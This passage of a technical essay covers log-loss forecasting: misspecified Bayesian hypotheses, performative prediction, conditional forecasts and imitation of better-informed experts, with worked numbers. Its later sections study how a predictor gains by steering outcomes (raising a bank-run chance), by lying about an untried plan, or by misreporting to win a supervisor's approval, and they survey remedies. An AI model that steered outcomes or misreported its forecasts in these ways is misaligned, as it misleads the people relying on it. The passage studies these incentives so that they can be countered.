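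The mixture bound rules out such failures when the set is countable, since each hypothesis can then have a positive weight. Ryabko adds that other standard ways of combining the hypotheses, besides Bayes' rule, seem to fail too. The simple predictor is not in the set, and no weighting of the set's members reproduces it. If a Bayesian added it to the set with any positive weight, their total log-loss would exceed the simple predictor's by at most a fixed number of nats.

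### What a Bayesian can do about it

Ryabko advises choosing a set large enough to include the truth, even if the worst-case average regret then cannot reach zero. The next table shows the effect for the fair coin, measured as total expected regret over 1,000 tosses against someone who knows the coin's bias.

| Agent's hypotheses | Coin with bias 0.75 | Coin with bias 0.6 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
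| 0.25 and 0.75, equally weighted | 0.7 | 54.8 | 130.7 |
| The same, plus 0.5 with weight 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 4.6 |
| Any bias, all equally plausible | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Adding one hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 limits the extra loss on the fair coin to 4.6 nats, an amount the original agent loses in about 50 tosses. If the coin does come from the bag, the added hypothesis increases the loss by 0.01 nats. Allowing every bias also removes the large losses, but it adds about two nats of avoidable loss when the original hypotheses were right.

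This is well worth doing for a coin, but in harder problems a sufficient set may be too large to use. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the posterior is guaranteed to concentrate as quickly as it would with a correct model only if the set contains every mixture of its members. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 has this property for a single toss. For ordinary regression, the set would have to include noise distributions of almost any shape, which they call impractical.

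Feder and Polyanskiy offer a remedy that adds less regret for some problems. They start from a broad family of distributions that is simple enough to learn, and add to the original set only the members of that family that are very close to it in KL divergence. A predictor designed for this slightly larger set does almost as well against the best original hypothesis as any predictor could, even when the true distribution is elsewhere in the family. The added regret often vanishes as the enlargement shrinks, but not always.

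The truth may lie outside the agent's set of hypotheses, however large that set is. An agent that allows for every possible bias of a coin still assumes that the order of tosses does not matter. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, its log-loss over 1,000 tosses is about 696 nats higher than that of a predictor that knows the pattern. Including the pattern in the prior with a weight of 0.001 would have limited the difference to 6.9 nats, but someone would have had to think of the pattern beforehand.

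A Bayesian agent can also check for signs that every hypothesis in its set is wrong. By the agent's own probabilities, a rival chosen in advance has a chance of at most $e^{-K}$ of beating it by *K* nats or more. Grünwald and van Ommen use an inequality of this kind to show that their mixture's advantage over the best hypothesis would have been almost impossible if the model were right. With the fair coin, a constant forecast of 0.5 leads the agent by an average of 10.6 nats after 100 tosses. By the agent's own probabilities, a lead that large had a chance of less than 1 in 40,000. Bayes' rule provides no remedy, because it only redistributes weight among hypotheses that already have some.

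Another response is to learn more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen raise each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 0.1, getting ten more heads than tails moves the odds only as far as getting one more head than tails normally would. Their method, Safe Bayes, chooses η from the data. It greatly reduced the squared error in their regression experiments, though they recommend ordinary Bayes for anyone who cares only about log-loss.

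For the fair coin, a fixed η of 0.1 only delays the problem. The lead must grow ten times as large before the forecasts swing as widely as before, which takes about 100 times as many tosses. The regret then approaches 0.144 nats per toss again. The lower η also weakens the mixture bound from $\ln(1/w)$ to $\ln(1/w)/\eta$. An agent that gave the true coin a weight of 0.01 could then lose up to 46 nats before recovering, instead of 4.6.

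## When forecasts change what happens

An agent with the right prior, a perfect memory and unlimited computing power can still have a reason to misreport if its forecasts affect what happens. Depositors who read that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Drivers who read that a road is clear may crowd onto it. The proof that honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

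### The term that stops being constant

Let $f(p)$ be the chance of an event when the agent announces a probability $p$, and suppose the agent knows $f$. Its expected log reward is

$$f(p)\ln p + (1-f(p))\ln(1-p) = -\mathrm{H}(f(p)) - \mathrm{KL}(f(p)\|p),$$

where $\mathrm{H}(f(p))$ is the entropy of an event with chance $f(p)$. This is the earlier reward identity with $f(p)$ as the true probability, and it still holds. What fails is the next step, which treated the entropy as a fixed number. Now the forecast changes both terms, and the agent may accept some divergence in return for lower entropy. Gibbs' inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares two forecasts of the same distribution, and here each forecast produces its own.

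Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split other proper scores in the same way. Under all of these scores, an agent can gain by bringing about a situation that is easier to predict.

### A forecast that is always right

In the simplest case, the chance of the event equals the probability $p$ that the agent announces, so $f(p) = p$. Every forecast is then exactly right, so its divergence is zero, but the rewards differ between forecasts.

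| Announced probability | True chance | KL divergence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.562 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.056 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward gives the predictor an incentive to make the world predictable, regardless of whether the event is good or bad, or even whether it happens. Announcing a probability of 0 also earns the maximum reward, which is zero, if the event then does not happen.

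### A forecast with partial influence

Now suppose the chance is $0.3 + 0.5p$. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance that it produces, and here only 0.6 is, because $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. Its expected reward is −0.673. To find the forecast with the highest reward, we differentiate the expected reward with respect to $p$:

$$f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

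The first term is the effect of changing the chance of the event, and the second is the effect of changing the forecast's accuracy. At 0.6 the second term is zero and the first is 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.203, so the agent gains by announcing slightly more than 0.6. A small error costs almost nothing at that point, while a small shift in the chance already pays. With $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$, the derivative is zero when

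$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p-0.6}{p(1-p)},$$

which has the solution $p \approx 0.824$.

| Announced probability | True chance | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.005 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.006 | −0.653 |
| 0.824 | 0.712 | 0.600 | 0.038 | −0.638 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.092 | −0.655 |

Announcing 0.824 instead of 0.6 lowers the entropy by 0.073 nats and raises the divergence by 0.038 nats, so the loss still falls. Anyone who trusts the announcement overestimates the chance by 0.11. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce loss, learning and steering. In the table, learning lowers the divergence and steering lowers the entropy.

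The Brier score does worse here because its expected penalty, $0.3 - 0.1p$, is lowest at $p = 1$. The agent therefore reports a probability of 1 when the true chance is only 0.8. The log reward prevents this by giving an infinite penalty for ruling out an outcome that then happens.

When several forecasts are self-consistent, steering can do real damage. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects its readers, with

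$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent announces 0.1, the chance of a run is exactly 0.1 and the bank is fairly safe. But the log reward is highest for a forecast of about 0.97, which raises the chance of a run to 0.94. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same reward, −0.325, but readers respond more strongly near 0.9, so the agent can gain more by exaggerating there.

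### How far another scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these cases are typical. For any strictly proper score and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a mild response under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, but another forecast scores higher. They also prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one, no self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is the best one. The derivative above shows why. At a self-consistent forecast, only the first term remains, and it is zero only if the response is flat there or the forecast is 0.5.

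They also limit the size of the error. For the log reward and two outcomes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\; p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor after $f'(p)$ never exceeds 0.224 in absolute value, so the best forecast is off by at most 0.224 times the steepest slope of the response. If that slope is 0.5, the error is at most 0.112, almost exactly the error in the second case. Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best forecast and the truth for 948 randomly generated linear responses, using five outcomes and the Brier score. Measured the same way, the error in the second case is 0.16.

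With two outcomes, we can design a score that makes the error as small as we like. For a proper score defined by a curve $G$, the same calculation gives an error of $f'(p)\,G'(p)/G''(p)$. If $G'(p) = e^{50p}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is 1/50 everywhere. The best forecast in the second case is then 0.62, at which the true chance is 0.61. To design the score, we need to know only a limit on the slope of $f$.

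The score that achieves this accuracy penalizes small errors very unevenly. The penalty is proportional to $G''$, which is about 4,000 times as large at a probability of 2/3 as at 1/2, so an agent that learns from such a score has little incentive to be accurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a similar guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that any score can guarantee is proportional to the strength of the influence.

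*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model for predictions with two outcomes. With audits, a simple class of scores removes the incentive to manipulate.

### Retraining until the forecast is stable

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely, so a model that fitted past data no longer fits once the bank uses it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues define two goals for such a model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that result from its own use. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those same data. In the second case above, 0.824 is optimal and 0.6 is stable.

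The usual remedy is to retrain on new data. In the second case, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 sees the event happen 55% of the time and moves to 0.55, then to 0.575, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough relative to how much the data shift when the model changes. They also show that retraining may not converge if any of these conditions is not met. For example, if an event happens exactly when its announced probability is below 0.5, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

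The theorem applies to log-loss only if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1, because the slope of log-loss is unbounded near those values and breaks the theorem's smoothness condition. For a single announced probability, retraining converges if the slope of the event's actual probability, as a function of the forecast, is between −1 and 1. In the bank example that slope is 1.225 at 0.6, so retraining moves the forecast away from 0.6. A newspaper that starts at 0.61 drifts up to 0.9, while one that starts at 0.59 drifts down to 0.1.

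Stable forecasts are much easier to find and check than optimal ones. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking a stable model requires only the data it produces, while checking an optimal one means comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce. A forecaster can check that 0.6 is stable by announcing it repeatedly and seeing whether the event happens 60% of the time. To find the optimal forecast, 0.824, the forecaster must know how likely the event would be after announcements it has never made.

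Many standard learning methods lead to stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any online algorithm does so if its average regret against the best fixed model in hindsight goes to zero. The fixed model is scored on the outcomes that the algorithm's own forecasts produced, so the algorithm gets no credit for steering those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that a prediction market's forecast is close to self-consistent if each trader is too small to move the price much.

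### Accurate but undesirable

Economists argued about self-consistent forecasts long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist, but they did not show how to find them.

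Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even when the outcome's response to the forecast jumps, provided the forecast affects the outcome but not the information the forecaster starts from. The method begins with an algorithm that stays calibrated against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The final forecaster chooses at random among the rules this algorithm used during training. With $n$ training examples, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

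If an event happens exactly when its announced probability is below 0.5, a forecaster can use randomness to pass a test that treats nearby forecasts alike. The forecaster randomly announces 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The event happens after every announcement of 0.499 and never after 0.5, so it happens half the time overall, which is close to both forecasts. Checking the two forecasts separately would show that each was badly wrong.

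Calibrated forecasts can also have a very high loss. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded test of calibration and still have the highest possible expected squared error. For example, the forecast of 0.5 in the first case above is exactly right but earns the lowest reward of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that seek stable models converge to the model with the highest loss.

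How serious this is depends on what the forecasts are for. Much of the work on performative prediction aims for low loss, and a stable model can fail by that standard. Oesterheld and colleagues aim for honesty instead, which makes the forecast with the lowest loss a failure. I find their view more convincing for public forecasts, because the loss doesn't measure whether the event is welcome. A newspaper that makes a bank run 94% likely has done well if the goal is low loss. But honesty alone is not enough either, since a forecast of 0.9 would also have been exactly right, with a run 90% likely.

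### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Often a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision that someone makes after reading it. The forecaster can then state the probability of the outcome under each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which many cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it. If the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 0.5, no single probability is correct, but the forecaster can correctly state a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. This only partly solves the problem if the forecast also affects the outcome in other ways, such as by frightening people into staying at home.

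Conditional forecasts can reward lying, because the forecaster can influence which decision is made. Suppose a manager who wants a project to succeed can choose between plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and plan B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected log reward is −0.693. If the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.2 but forecasts B honestly, the manager chooses B and the expected reward rises to −0.562. The lie is never exposed, because nobody tries A. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm used these numbers in 2010 to illustrate a proof that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies if the manager always picks the plan with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues extend this result to a wide class of ways forecasts can influence decisions.

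Several remedies change what the forecaster is paid for:

- **The manager's own payoff.** If the forecaster earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, lying about A lowers the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.25. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score to reward accuracy about the chosen plan. The manager must be able to state a payoff for every outcome and must know a minimum gap between the plans' expected payoffs, so that the added score is too small to change the choice. The added score must also be bounded, which rules out the plain log reward.
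- **Random choices.** The manager can give every plan some chance and divide the score by the probability of the plan chosen. In expectation each plan then counts equally, so influencing the choice gains nothing. But the manager must sometimes carry out a plan that looks bad, and must know the exact probabilities.
- **Estimated divergence.** Since the entropy causes the problem, the manager can estimate it and remove it from the score. This requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same plan.

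The last remedy also works for the second case, with no decision involved. Suppose the agent announces 0.6 and the event then has two independent chances to happen. Boeken and colleagues' formula for the Brier score gives a penalty of 0.16 if it happens both times, 0.36 if it happens neither time and −0.24 if it happens once. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected penalty is zero, and any other announcement has a positive expected penalty. No exact version exists for log-loss, because it would need an unbiased estimate of the entropy. With a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the true probability, and the entropy is not a polynomial.

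In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two forecasters compete instead. Each earns their own log reward minus the other's, and the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster lies about plan A while the other is honest, the manager still chooses A. The liar's expected log reward is −0.916 and the honest forecaster's is −0.693, so the liar loses 0.223. Any gain from an easier prediction goes to both forecasters and cancels, just as the benchmark cancels when we compare two agents' regrets. Hudson proves that the manager picks the best plan in every equilibrium, and that among scores that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can ensure this.

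The same approach fixes the second case if the chance depends on the average of the two forecasters' announcements. When both announce the same number, neither gains from a small shift in the chance, so only accuracy matters and both settle on 0.6.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's payoff stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and payoff kept rising. Hudson warns that a model might steer even if its training never rewarded steering, for example if it searches for high-scoring predictions and is then used in a situation where it can influence the result.

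A forecaster may also care which decision is made. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that reports its probability of success, earns a proper score and also benefits if a supervisor approves it to act. They prove that, unless approval is worth too much to the agent, the approval rule that is best for the supervisor always gives some agents a reason to misreport. The supervisor can allow for this by raising the reported probability required for approval. Suppose the supervisor wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.7, and approval is worth 0.05 nats to the agent. The threshold should then be about 0.83, because an agent with a chance of exactly 0.7 loses 0.05 nats of expected score by reporting 0.83, which cancels the benefit of approval. Only agents with a better chance gain by reaching the threshold. The supervisor therefore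 approves the right agents, but can't tell apart those between 0.7 and 0.83, who all report 0.83. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how much approval is worth to the agents.

### When the output is an action

An agent's actions usually affect what happens next. Kumar and colleagues include these actions in the agent's history, so the probability of a history depends on the agent's policy. The agent and the target policy then generate different histories, so regret no longer reduces to an expected KL divergence between two forecasts of the same outcome.

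An agent can also keep accumulating regret without gaining information. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25, and the agent doesn't know which is which. At each step it can toss either coin and earn a point for heads, or decline to toss and take half a point. A first toss of either coin also has an expected reward of half a point, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to toss. If it always declines, it earns 0.25 points less per step, on average, than an agent that knows which coin is which. A forecaster's total regret is limited because it learns about the coin whenever not knowing it lowers its expected reward. The agent that always declines never sees a toss, so it keeps losing reward without learning which coin is better.

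### Imitating an expert who knows more

Imitation turns action back into prediction. We can train a model with log-loss to predict what an expert will do next, then let it act by sampling actions from its forecasts. This seems to avoid the difficulty, but it can fail when the expert knows something the model does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

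The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that watches many such experts correctly learns that they choose each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if an expert had made it, and becomes certain of finding the prize, although its true chance is 0.5.

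A noisier example of theirs shows how the mistake persists. One of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best machine, $a$ the machine played and $o$ the result. Someone watching the expert should update by

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \mid a, o) \propto \mathbb{P}(\theta)\,\mathbb{P}(a \mid \theta)\,\mathbb{P}(o \mid \theta, a).$$

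The factor $\mathbb{P}(a \mid \theta)$ is there because the expert's choice is evidence about θ. The model's own choice is not, since the model made it without knowing θ. The correction is to drop that factor for the model's own actions:

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto \mathbb{P}(\theta)\,\mathbb{P}(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the study of causation, means that $a$ is an intervention, imposed from outside the process that normally produces it. The table shows how one play of machine 3 changes the odds that machine 3, rather than any one of the others, is the best machine.

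| Treatment of the model's own choice | Odds after no payout | Odds after a payout |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 18 |
| As an intervention | Divided by 3 | Multiplied by 3 |

If the model treats its own choices as evidence, it becomes more confident in a machine each time the machine fails to pay. After five failures in a row, it gives machine 3 a probability of 0.89 of being the best. With the correction, the probability is about 0.001. Treating choices as evidence is right for a spectator watching an expert, because an expert who keeps returning to a machine that doesn't pay probably knows something, but the model is applying this rule to its own choices.

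Ortega and colleagues ran the model three times with the correction and three times without it, for 20 rounds each. In one run without the correction, the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs with the correction, the model was playing mostly machine 1 by the end.

The proof that log-loss favours the optimal forecast still holds, but it applies to histories like those in training, in which an expert chose every action. Once the model acts, its histories contain choices that no expert made. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training on histories that contain the model's own actions. At each step the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert says what they would have done, and log-loss scores the model's prediction against that answer. Because the model's past actions reflect no hidden knowledge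 in these histories, the corrected forecasts have the lowest log-loss.

This method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Ortega and colleagues left open how to work from recordings alone. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that contains the model's action doesn't solve this, because the expert in it may have faced a different hidden situation. Even a complete set of recordings would have this problem, so any solution needs assumptions about what the experts knew.

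The mistake disappears when observations reveal what the expert knew. If the prize box has a label that the model can read, the model's own choice adds no information, and both update rules give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the same of language models, which learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. If a user's messages make the situation clear, it matters little that the model treats its own earlier sentences as evidence. If they leave it unclear, a chatbot may guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and later treat that guess as evidence that it does.
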